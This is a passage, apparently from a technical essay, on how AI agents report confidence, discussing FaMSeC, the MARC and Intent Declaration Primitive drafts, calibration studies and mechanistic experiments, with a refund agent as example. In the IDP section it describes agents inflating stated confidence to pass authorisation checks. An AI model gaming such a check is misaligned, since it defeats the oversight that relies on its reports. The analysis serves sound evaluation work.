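In one of their examples, the score is equally likely to be 25 or −5, and the standard is 0. Then $U$ is 12.5, $L$ is 2.5 and the indicator is 0.67. The chance of meeting the standard is 50%, so neither 0.67 nor the 0.83 obtained by rescaling the indicator to run from 0 to 1 is a probability of success. The indicator is high because the possible gain is five times the possible loss, so it combines confidence with stakes. A variant that ignores the size of gains and losses gives $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so anyone can recover $p$ from it. Israelsen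 and colleagues recommend this variant for tasks that either succeed or fail.

The factors can also show why confidence is low. In 10,000 simulations of an optimal policy for the delivery vehicle, the pursuer caught the vehicle slightly more often than the vehicle reached its goal, so the expected-outcome indicator was below zero. Since the policy was already optimal, the low score came from the road network and the starting positions, and a better solver would not have helped. When the optimal policy is unknown, solver quality is assessed by comparing the spread of rewards a policy earns with that of a reference solver, and a separate model is trained to predict performance on tasks the agent hasn't tried.

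FaMSeC calculates its numbers, which a language-model agent usually can't do. The agent has no explicit table of states and probabilities on which to simulate a refund 10,000 times, so it generates its assessments as text, like the rest of its output. Even a planner's simulations depend on its own model of the world. If its map doesn't show that a road is closed, every simulated run will treat the road as open, and the expected-outcome indicator will be too high. The model-validity indicator is meant to catch such errors by comparing predictions with observations, but Israelsen and colleagues leave its calculation, along with those for user intent and past performance, to future work.

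The past-performance indicator looks the easiest to adapt to refunds. The shop's software can look up how often auditors approved the agent's earlier decisions on similar cases and put that figure in the report, so the agent doesn't have to assess itself.

### MARC

Two proposals from 2026 define reports that language-model agents could produce. Both are Internet-Drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard, and such drafts expire after six months unless the author replaces them.

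The first is a profile for disclosing uncertainty, which the pseudonymous author c4tz (2026) presents in *MARC*. Version 02, dated 3 May, expired on 4 November, and there seems to be no newer version.

Under MARC, a component called the controller, which can be the model itself or software around it, goes through the same steps at each decision point:

1. It estimates, from 0 to 1, whether the system can handle the request reliably with the resources it has.
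2. It scores five sources of uncertainty from 0 to 1 and names the main one. The sources are ambiguity, missing evidence, a capability limit, conflicting evidence and safety constraints.
3. It selects one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve information, use another tool, think further, abstain, or escalate to a human.
4. It states what the confidence is about.
5. If it has selected an answer, it makes a separate estimate that the answer is correct or acceptable for its purpose.

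The record also holds a confidence band (low, medium or high) and a recommended next step. The scores for the five sources rate severity, so they need not add up to one.

In c4tz's example, capability is 0.41, ambiguity is 0.78 and missing evidence is 0.22. The controller chooses to ask a clarifying question, and the band is "low". The target field shows that "low" refers to whether a direct answer would be suitable. Someone who saw only the band might think the agent doubted its question.

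The source of uncertainty matters because equally low confidence can call for different remedies. If the request is ambiguous, the controller should normally ask the user. If evidence is missing, it should retrieve some. If sources conflict, it should look further or escalate. If the task is beyond the system's abilities, it should find a tool that helps, abstain, or pass the case to a person. For a shop, knowing the source may be more useful than a precise number, since staff can tell what to do next from "no photograph" but not from "55%".

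MARC suits an assistant that answers questions better than it suits an agent that moves money, because it treats a tool as a way to reduce uncertainty before answering. When the controller selects a tool, the confidence band by default describes whether a direct answer would be suitable, and the record need not contain any confidence that using the tool is right. A refund payment is also a tool call, so a shop that followed the defaults could log a payment with no confidence figure for it. To record that figure, the shop would have to switch the target to "action suitability", which c4tz allows.

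There is also no target for the success of a whole task, and no category for a case the rule doesn't cover. The shop could file such a case under ambiguity or missing evidence, but neither the customer nor a search can supply a rule that nobody has written. c4tz includes safety in the list for convenience, but acknowledges that it is more a constraint on what the system may do than a kind of uncertainty.

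Each operator decides what counts as low, medium or high and must document the thresholds. One company's "high" can mean 70% and another's 95%, so c4tz warns recipients not to assume that different operators' bands match. Users should see percentages only after the operator has calibrated them for the kind of task and tested how people react to them. c4tz also recommends wording such as "the request is ambiguous" over "I feel unsure". A system can follow all these rules and still be badly calibrated. Conformance covers the structure and meaning of the record, and c4tz states that it doesn't show the record to be accurate.

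### The Intent Declaration Primitive

The second draft is *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). Version 05, dated 30 June, expires on 30 December and seems to be the latest. Its intended status is "Standards Track", which is Sato's aim and not a decision by the IETF.

Sato's main concern is the audit trail. Before each action, the agent submits a declaration to enforcement software, which signs it and writes it to a tamper-evident log. The software then checks the shop's authorisation rules and allows or denies the action. The agent can't invent a justification afterwards, because the log already holds the one it gave. The declaration includes the action, the goal, the type of reasoning (such as following a rule, drawing an inference or obeying an instruction), a short explanation, and the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action is appropriate.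 A separate field shows whether the agent thinks a human should decide, so a refund agent can state 0.95 and still ask for approval because the sum is large.

Sato calls the confidence number self-reported and notes that the enforcement software can't verify it at submission. Sato put this more bluntly in version 04, of 10 June, telling implementers to treat the number as "a declaration, not a guarantee". That version also had a reduced format in which simple agents could leave the number out, and the software would then log 0.5. Anyone analysing such a log would have to exclude these entries, which would otherwise look like real reports of 50% confidence.

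"Appropriate" is harder to score than "correct under the refund policy". Sato doesn't define who judges appropriateness or how, and without a judgment nobody can measure calibration. Version 05 adds a warning for miscalibrated agents, but it uses the software's response as a proxy for the outcome. It compares the number of high-confidence declarations (0.80 or more) with the number of actions that the software denied or sent to a human, over a window of at least ten declarations. A wrong refund therefore counts in the agent's favour if the software permits it, and an agent that is sure a refund is right is still marked down if it asks for human approval because the amount is large.

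The ratio in the rule's text is also the inverse of the ratio in the warning record's format. The record format, which fits Sato's own explanation better, divides all denials and escalations in the window by the number of high-confidence declarations, and a result above 0.40 triggers a warning. Suppose an agent states 0.90 on five actions, all permitted, and 0.50 on five others, all denied. Its confidence separated the two groups perfectly, but the ratio is 5/5, or 1, so the software issues a warning for overconfidence.

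An agent that reports incomplete input must state a confidence below 0.60, even if its decisions in that situation are usually right. When the software denies an action, it must tell the agent which fields would have to change for it to permit the action. Sato's sample guidance mentions a required confidence of 0.75 or above, so an agent that had stated 0.70 would know to state at least 0.75 on its next attempt. But Sato elsewhere forbids guidance that reveals such thresholds, and lists inflated confidence among the attacks to expect.

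The Intent Declaration Primitive is useful as an audit log even if the agent's stated confidence is inaccurate. After a bad refund, for example, there is still a signed record of what the agent intended. The weak point is that authorisation rules use the stated confidence, which gives agents a reason to state whatever number gets an action approved.

### A report for the cracked kettle

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay before a photograph has arrived. A report that borrows the more useful parts of these designs could look like this:

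| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed decision | Pay a refund of $80 |
| Target | An auditor with the full file would find this payment correct under the policy |
| Stated confidence | 55% |
| Clarity of the request | 0.9: the customer asks for a refund and the order is easy to identify |
| Rule coverage | 0.8: the policy extends the 30 days for damaged goods but gives no new limit |
| Evidence | 0.4: only the customer's message shows that the kettle arrived cracked |
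| Conflicting sources | None found |
| Tool failures | None: both lookups returned complete records |
| Main source of doubt | Missing evidence |
| What would help | A photograph of the kettle |
| Stakes, from the shop's software | $80, hard to recover once paid |

Staff can check several entries against the file, such as the missing photograph and the two successful lookups, but not the 55%.

If the agent asks for a photograph instead of making the payment, that is a different decision and needs a new report. The target is now the claim that asking is correct, and the stated confidence might be 95%. When the photograph arrives and shows a crack, the agent might file a third report that raises the evidence score to 0.9 and confidence in the payment to 90%. But the photograph would look the same if the customer had dropped the kettle last week. In that case the agent would be more confident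 in a wrong payment, and the report would not show why it was wrong.

### Combining the factors

Three factors in the kettle report have numerical scores: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A developer who wants a single number from them could take the mean, the minimum or the product:

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4}{3} = 0.70, \qquad \min(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.4) = 0.40, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \approx 0.29.$$

Each choice rests on an assumption about how the factors work together. With the mean, a clear request can make up for missing evidence, which is wrong here because a clear request doesn't show that the kettle arrived cracked. The minimum is appropriate if a decision is only as good as its weakest support, and it would stay at 0.40 if rule coverage also fell to 0.4. The product falls with every imperfect factor, so it depends on how many there are. Adding a fourth factor with a score of 0.9, such as the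 quality of the tool results, raises the mean to 0.75 but lowers the product to 0.26.

If the three scores were the probabilities of three independent conditions, and the payment were correct exactly when all three held, the product would be the probability of a correct payment. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely condition, so the mean of 0.70 would be too high. The lower limit applies when no two conditions ever fail together, because their chances of failing, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, then add up to a 0.9 chance that the payment is wrong.

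The scores aren't probabilities of this kind. An evidence score of 0.4 is a model's rating of how good the evidence is, and another model might rate the same file at 0.6. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), an earlier paper on FaMSeC, also lets each factor have its own scale, as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence. Averaging a score that runs from −1 to 1 with one that runs from 0 to 1 would give a number with no obvious meaning.

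A combined score becomes a probability only when someone fits it to outcomes. If auditors had found that 75% of past payments with a minimum score near 0.40 were correct, then a minimum of 0.40 would mean about a 75% chance that a payment is correct. Until then, the shop can at most use a combined score to rank cases, and the ranking depends on the formula. A case with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 has a lower mean (0.67) than the kettle case, but a higher minimum (0.60) and a higher product (0.294 against 0.288).

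### Does assessing the parts help?

There is some experimental evidence on whether a model judges its confidence better when it assesses parts of a decision separately, but it comes from tasks fairly different from handling refunds.

In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,000 Japanese questions that require combining two or three facts, such as whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model had to write each supporting fact in a fixed format (subject, relation, object) with a confidence score, and then give the answer with a separate score. In a comparison method, the model gave a single score for the whole chain of facts. A third method sampled ten responses and used the share that contained a given fact as the confidence in that fact.

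| Model | ECE, one stated score for the chain | ECE, one stated score per fact | ECE, agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.295 | 0.297 | 0.172 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.190 |
| Phi-4 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.107 |

Stated scores for each fact were about as badly calibrated as a single stated score for the whole chain. Ishii and colleagues write that scoring each fact gives lower ECE than scoring the chain, but in these results that is true of the sampled scores, not the stated ones. They also measured how well the scores ranked the facts, using the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of facts kept, with the most confident kept first. Separate stated scores raised this area from 0.73 to 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.55 to 0.57 for Phi-4, and left it at 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick.

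Scores for separate facts can also show where a chain of reasoning went wrong. In Ishii and colleagues' illustration, a model correctly answers that Kurosawa won first but gives 1980 as the year of his first award, when the dataset has 1951. The answer gets a confidence of 0.8, which hides the mistake, while the wrong fact gets 0.3. Earlier work found right answers with wrong support in 31% of instances in the same dataset. Fact-level confidence detected such cases with an AUROC of up to 0.84. Scoring the facts and the answer together also improved the calibration of the answer's confidence, by 43% in the best case.

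A refund agent can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. It might refund the kettle because it misread 34 days as 24, when the refund was actually due because the kettle was damaged. An audit of outcomes would miss the error, and the same misreading would produce a wrong payment on the next late return. A confidence score for each fact gives the shop a chance to notice the error if the agent has some doubt about the date.

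In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, both old models by now, grade conversations between users and an assistant. In the basic version, the model gave a probability for every possible grade, and the most probable grade became the prediction. In the structured version, the model assessed each grade, looked for errors in its assessment and revised it before giving probabilities. They tested both versions on 314 conversations of about six turns, which human annotators had rated on eight qualities.

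| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for every grade | 0.591 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| The same, with a written assessment of each grade | 0.697 | 0.301 | 0.256 |
| The same, with an adjustment afterwards | 0.740 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

Written assessments made confidence better at separating right grades from wrong ones but made calibration much worse. The adjustment in the last row lowers confidence when the model also gives high probabilities to grades far from the one it predicted. This adjustment returned calibration error to about its original level. It also improved AUROC, because it uses the scores for the other grades and so can change the order of predictions by confidence.

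Most of the gain in discrimination may have come from having the model reconsider its judgment, rather than from dividing the assessment into grades. On the same conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues also tried reflection with a single confidence score for the model's answer, and got an AUROC of 0.687 and an ECE of 0.080. Discrimination was nearly the same as with a separate assessment of every grade, and calibration was far better, although they attribute the low ECE partly to scores that clustered in a narrow range.

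Ishii and colleagues' models scored facts, and Bodhwani and colleagues' models scored possible grades. Both were rating candidate answers or parts of an answer, so neither experiment tested factors such as missing evidence or rule coverage. The results give little reason to expect that filling in a form will make an agent's overall number better calibrated. They do suggest that separate assessments can improve ranking in some models and help people find the weak point in a decision. The kettle report would help the shop find that weak point even if the shop ignored the 55%.

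### Before or after the decision

If the confidence field comes first in a report, the model can't base the number on its written assessments, because it hasn't written them yet. If the field comes after the decision, the model generates the number from text that already includes the decision, and may lean towards a number that justifies it.

c4tz separates capability before a decision from confidence afterwards partly for this reason, citing work by Kumaran from 2026. According to c4tz, it provides evidence that commitment to an answer can bias a model's confidence, as can the visibility of the model's own earlier output. That fits the finding in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as theirs.

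Having the agent report its confidence before it decides avoids that bias but also changes what the number refers to. Before the refund agent has chosen anything, it can only estimate how likely it is to be able to settle the case, and it might reasonably write 90%. After it proposes to pay without a photograph, it might write 55% as its confidence in that payment. The 35-point difference would come from estimating two different things, so it would not show that reporting before or after the decision produces better numbers.

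Having a model reason before it states its confidence doesn't consistently help. It improved discrimination in the DeepSeek model that Podolak and Verma studied. But when Ishii and colleagues had models reason freely before stating confidence in each fact, ranking got worse for GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4 and slightly better for Llama 4 Maverick, while calibration error barely changed for any of them.

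None of these results isolates the effect of field order in a report. A developer could test this by giving the agent the same proposed decision and the same target each time, and changing only whether the confidence number comes before or after the factor assessments. A second comparison would hide the agent's own decision and have a fresh run of the same model assess it from the file. Both cost little to run on a few hundred audited refunds, and a shop that plans to rely on the number should probably run them before choosing a format.

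## Stated confidence and token probability compared on the same answers

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on an open-weight model, so it can read the token probabilities as well as the agent's stated confidence. For one payment, the agent states 55%, but the token "pay" had a probability of 0.93. The shop needs to know which kind of figure better predicts whether the agent's decisions are right. Researchers have compared the two on single questions since 2022 and have disagreed about which is better, largely because they measured token confidence in different ways and did not always score the same answers.

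### Three early comparisons

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. The answers stayed fixed, so training changed only the confidence. They then tested the model on two unfamiliar sets of questions, one on multiplication and division and one where each question had several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

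| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number performed clearly better than the token score on the first set of questions. On the second set it performed worse than the token score and no better than a constant. GPT-3 can split its probability among the 46 primes below 208, as the coding agent did among three working commands, so the token score for a correct prime can be low. Multiplication and division questions have one right answer, written in digits, so the token score doesn't have this problem.

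In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions, and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. The models had no special training for this. Their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4 on trivia, ECE was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with token probabilities.

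Most of the models did not return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues instead compared stated confidence with how often a model repeated its answer. They sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. The prompt for those samples did not ask for a probability, so the two figures could refer to different answers. Stated confidence was not better in every case. Claude 1 had a higher ECE on science questions when it stated its confidence (0.265 against 0.216). With Llama 2, stated confidence halved the ECE on trivia but was worse at ranking answers.

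The wording of the request mattered about as much as the choice between the two measures. These are the ECEs for GPT-3.5:

| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess and its probability in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, then its probability in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
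| Four guesses and their probabilities in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

On science questions, stated confidence does better than sampling agreement if the model gives the probability along with its answer, but worse if it gives the probability in a second reply. Asking the model for four guesses helps much more than either, perhaps because it has to consider alternatives.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favorable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They tested five models of the same period on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. Most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, as people's often are. When the models were simply asked for their confidence, GPT-4 had an average AUROC of 0.63, and the three other chat models and GPT-3 were between 0.51 and 0.56. None of the five prompts they tried was best in every case,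 and some lowered ECE mainly by making the answers more accurate. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not help anyone find an error because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

Methods that read the model's internals did better in their tests, but AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.605, which is still poor. This doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, whose main claim was about calibration and who used easier factual questions and a different comparison method.

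### Changing only the measurement

Kim and Kang designed their 2026 experiment to remove these differences. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets in their own words, using the prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* for eliciting a guess and its probability. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and measured the token score after different texts.

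| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. Stated confidence therefore ranks answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read in the prompt that produced the answer. Switching from the bare question to that prompt changed the AUROC gap between the two measures by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the gap after the bare question (0.145). The better measure by AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported. The better measure by ECE also changed in 8 of the 20, though not necessarily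 the same 8.

Kim and Kang edited the prompt one piece at a time to find out which part mattered. The instruction to give only a short guess had the largest effect, while the request for a probability changed token AUROC by at most about 0.03. The short-guess instruction probably matters because a token score depends on the form of an answer as well as its content. If someone asks a chat model whether to refund the kettle, it tends to open with something like "Based on the policy", so the one-word reply "pay" is improbable however strongly the evidence favours payment. After an instruction to reply in one word, the score mostly reflects the choice between "pay" and "refuse".

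An answer also scores higher after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question with a prompt that asked only for a short guess, and the two answers differed on about 60% of questions. On those questions, the answer from the confidence prompt scored 0.318 higher than the short guess when both followed the confidence prompt, and 0.121 lower when both followed the short-guess prompt. A threshold fitted to the agent's own decisions will therefore be wrong for decisions that a person or another agent proposes.

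Whether stated or token confidence does better under ECE depends on how accurate the model is, as a rough calculation shows. Stated confidence averaged 0.91 on right answers and 0.81 on wrong ones, so this calculation uses 0.86 as a typical value. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, stated confidence is 0.16 too high. Token confidence after the bare question averages 0.15, which is 0.55 too low, so stated confidence does better. In the original prompt, token confidence averages 0.73, which is only 0.03 too high, so token confidence does better. If the model gets only 30% right, token confidence does better in both cases, because 0.15 and 0.73 are both closer to 0.30 than 0.86 is. With these averages, the better measure after the bare question changes at an accuracy of about 50%.

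The marking rule can also determine which score appears better calibrated. Requiring an exact match with the listed answer lowered measured accuracy by 0.106. With the bare question, this moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in favour of token confidence, because accuracy moved towards the low token score and away from the high stated one. With the original prompt, where both scores were already too high, the gap moved by only 0.005.

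The preceding text mattered much less when the models chose a lettered option. The measure with the higher AUROC never changed, and ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, though the shift reached 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset. An agent that picks "pay", "refuse" or "ask" from a fixed list is closer to this format than to free text. In the free-text format, four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters showed shifts at least as large as those of the small models. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

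### Stated confidence also depends on wording

Xiong and colleagues think stated confidence has the advantage of being about an answer's meaning, not its wording. Kim and Kang's results support this only in part. They gave the models answers and asked for a probability. On trivia questions where the dataset listed two different wordings of the right answer, the models stated 0.152 more confidence on average in the standard wording than in the first alternative. The standard wording was also closer to how the models themselves wrote the answer.

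They then compared the right answer with a plausible wrong one from another model to the same question. The models stated more confidence in the right answer in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer ranked higher 55% of the time, well below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers across different questions. The two figures come from different sets of answers, but the difference resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that token certainty was better at identifying hard questions than at picking the right response to a given one. A shop that asks its agent to rate "pay" and "refuse" separately and takes the higher number may learn little from the comparison.

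On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own answer about as much confidence as the right one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt did not identify who had written the answer, so this may be more because the model judged the answer likely to be correct than because it preferred its own work.

### Do the two measures agree with each other?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence rises and falls with token probability from one question to the next, as it would if models were simply reporting their token confidence. The study covered 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On the eight of ten tasks that had fixed answer options, each model chose an option and stated a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this with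 the token probability of the chosen option. They measured agreement mainly by correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. They also measured how far apart the scores were and how well stated confidence matched accuracy.

Stated confidence and token probability, each averaged over all the questions in a given combination of model, task and prompt, had a correlation of 0.48 across combinations. Question by question, the average correlation was only 0.135, which means one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Much of the 0.48 correlation arose because models with instruction tuning (post-training to follow requests) had higher averages on both scores. Among those models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

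Part of the weakness comes from stated scores that barely vary. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If an agent writes "9" both when its token confidence is 0.70 and when it is 0.95, nobody can recover the difference from the stated score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case where instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. For such models, the entropy of the token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. In the 30-model study, more widely spread stated scores were associated with a higher correlation between the two measures, but also with larger distances between them.

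The evidence that stated confidence and token probability agree more on easier items is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' abstract suggests. The trend was not statistically reliable across all eight tasks. It became reliable only after they left out one task, in which models pick a humorous misspelling of a film or artist's name. Accuracy on that task was low but agreement was high, possibly because both scores tracked how familiar the names looked.

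Instruction tuning had a clearer effect on calibration than on the agreement between stated confidence and token probability. The average correlation between the two was 0.172 in instruction-tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Stated confidence was less well calibrated in the tuned models, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 in the base models. On free-text trivia, where Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy in place of token probability, the ten tuned models had correlations between 0.15 and 0.59. On questions about a passage in a conversation, none exceeded 0.25.

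They also put short remarks before the task, such as praise for the previous answer, criticism of it, or nonsense about talking to a toaster. The table gives averages for three base models.

| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence, 0 to 10 | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
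| Instruction to reflect the token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised stated confidence the most, while criticism and nonsense each raised it by a similar, smaller amount. Some of the effect may therefore come from the presence of extra text rather than its attitude. All three kinds of remark weakened the agreement between stated confidence and token confidence. The instruction to reflect the token probabilities made no significant difference, so a model asked to report its internal probabilities may not do so.

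A customer's message could affect a refund agent in the same way. If flattery raises the agent's stated confidence by a few points, a threshold that worked on last month's complaints could let through a different share of this month's. The changes in the table are small, at most 0.4 on a ten-point scale, but they matter more when most scores are close together.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

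A fair comparison evaluates stated confidence and token confidence on the same answer, with the same label. If separate prompts produce the answers for each measure, differences in accuracy get mixed up with differences in confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used separate prompts to test seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token confidence in the African languages but not in English. The contrast between languages is still informative because the same two prompts were used for both, but the size of the calibration gap depends partly on which answers each prompt produced.

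The token score must also belong to the model's own answer. Some evaluators score the dataset's reference answer instead, and Kim and Kang found that this often makes token confidence look better at ranking. They recommend measuring the score with the same prompt the system will use. For the refund agent, that is the full prompt that led to the decision, including the policy and the order record. A report should give that prompt, the exact request for a stated confidence, and the rules for combining token probabilities and marking answers. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 published studies, and for only 11 of the methods did the studies clearly state the text that preceded the probability.

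The shop should log the decision, the stated confidence and the token probabilities from the same run, and have an auditor judge the decision without seeing either score. The analyst should compute both AUROC and ECE for each score, then resample the audited decisions many times and recompute both measures each time. If the difference between the two scores on a measure often changes sign, the audit is too small to show which score is better on that measure. The analyst can also recalibrate both scores on one set of decisions and compare them on another.

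None of the studies discussed here compares stated confidence with token probabilities for the strongest current models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured only stated confidence, testing 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. The comparison with token probabilities will be difficult for outsiders to run on many hosted models because logprobs are unavailable.

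### Is either one the real confidence?

Token probability is not necessarily a better measure of what a model believes than the confidence it states. Token probabilities do determine what the model writes, and they are available without asking the model for them. But the probability of the same answer changes greatly with the text before it. Even if only the prompt that produced the answer is used, the result is the probability that the model writes that text, not the probability that the text is right.

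Stated confidence arguably addresses the right question more directly than token probability, because the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. But it also changes with praise, irrelevant remarks, the wording of a correct answer, and whether the model states it in the same reply as the answer. Both measures change with the prompt, so this sensitivity is not a reason to reject only one of them.

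Stated confidence would add nothing to an internal score if it were only a noisy copy of that score. A small result from Zhang and colleagues bears on this. They sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. Stated confidence may therefore contain information that the frequency of each answer does not. The evidence is only suggestive, because the unweighted votes came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and that difference alone could have affected accuracy.

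For small open models on short factual questions, token confidence from the original prompt is the better default for ranking answers, by 0.757 to 0.702 in Kim and Kang's averages. It loses that advantage when many different answers would be right, as with the prime numbers, or when the provider withholds the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that stated confidence is what users rely on. If the shop's staff see "90%" beside a refund, they need to know how often refunds marked "90%" are right, and they can't learn that from a token score they never see, even a well-calibrated one.

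## How a model produces the number it states

Scoring stated confidence against outcomes shows how useful it is, but not where the number comes from. When the refund agent writes "55%", the number may reflect some assessment of the payment inside the model. It may also be just the kind of number that people write after a sentence about missing evidence. A sceptic could argue that it is only more text, in four steps:

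1. The model generates the number one token at a time, like everything else it writes.
2. It comes up with the number only when it reaches the request for one, by looking back at the words of the question and answer. It made no assessment while it was answering.
3. If anything else inside the model affects the number, it is only how probable the answer's tokens were.
4. Another model that read the same words could therefore produce an equally good number.

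The sceptic concludes that the number carries no information about the model's own state, beyond what the transcript and the token probabilities already show.

The model generates the number as text, but the number can still depend on an earlier computation, just as the printed total on a receipt depends on what the till added up. The computation before the model picks the digits is the important part, and researchers can examine it in open-weight models.

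### When the model works out its confidence

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer updates a long list of numbers called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. A mechanism called attention also lets each position use activations from earlier positions, but not later ones. When the model writes a confidence figure, it can therefore use both the words so far and what it computed while processing them.

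In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow to find out when confidence arises. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating its confidence, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later. If the sceptic is right, the model computes its confidence at the colon, and changing the activations at the line break should not shift the rating.

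The first method they used was activation steering. The researchers average the activations over high-confidence answers, subtract the average over low-confidence answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations $h$ on a new question:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed the stated confidence, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

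Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model, and its confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer at a time. Restoring those at the line break recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring those at the colon in a late layer recovered nearly all of it.

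The line break appears to hold information about confidence, not just a copy of the answer from which the model works out its confidence later. When researchers moved line-break activations between questions, activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused some disruption but no such shift.

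Finally, they used a shorter prompt and blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result at the line break that follows, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

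This is probably not the only route, since blocking it left most ratings unchanged. With the original prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the hundred or so tokens of instructions between them. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant pathway, but not the only one, in the settings they studied. They found the same general pattern with numerical ratings, on mathematics and exam questions, and in the models Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small (a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model).

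These results contradict the sceptic's claim that the model makes no assessment until asked. But in the main experiments, the model was told to give only a rating. A refund agent filling in a confidence report may write several assessments between making its decision and stating its number, and those could change or override any assessment it stored earlier.

### More than token probability

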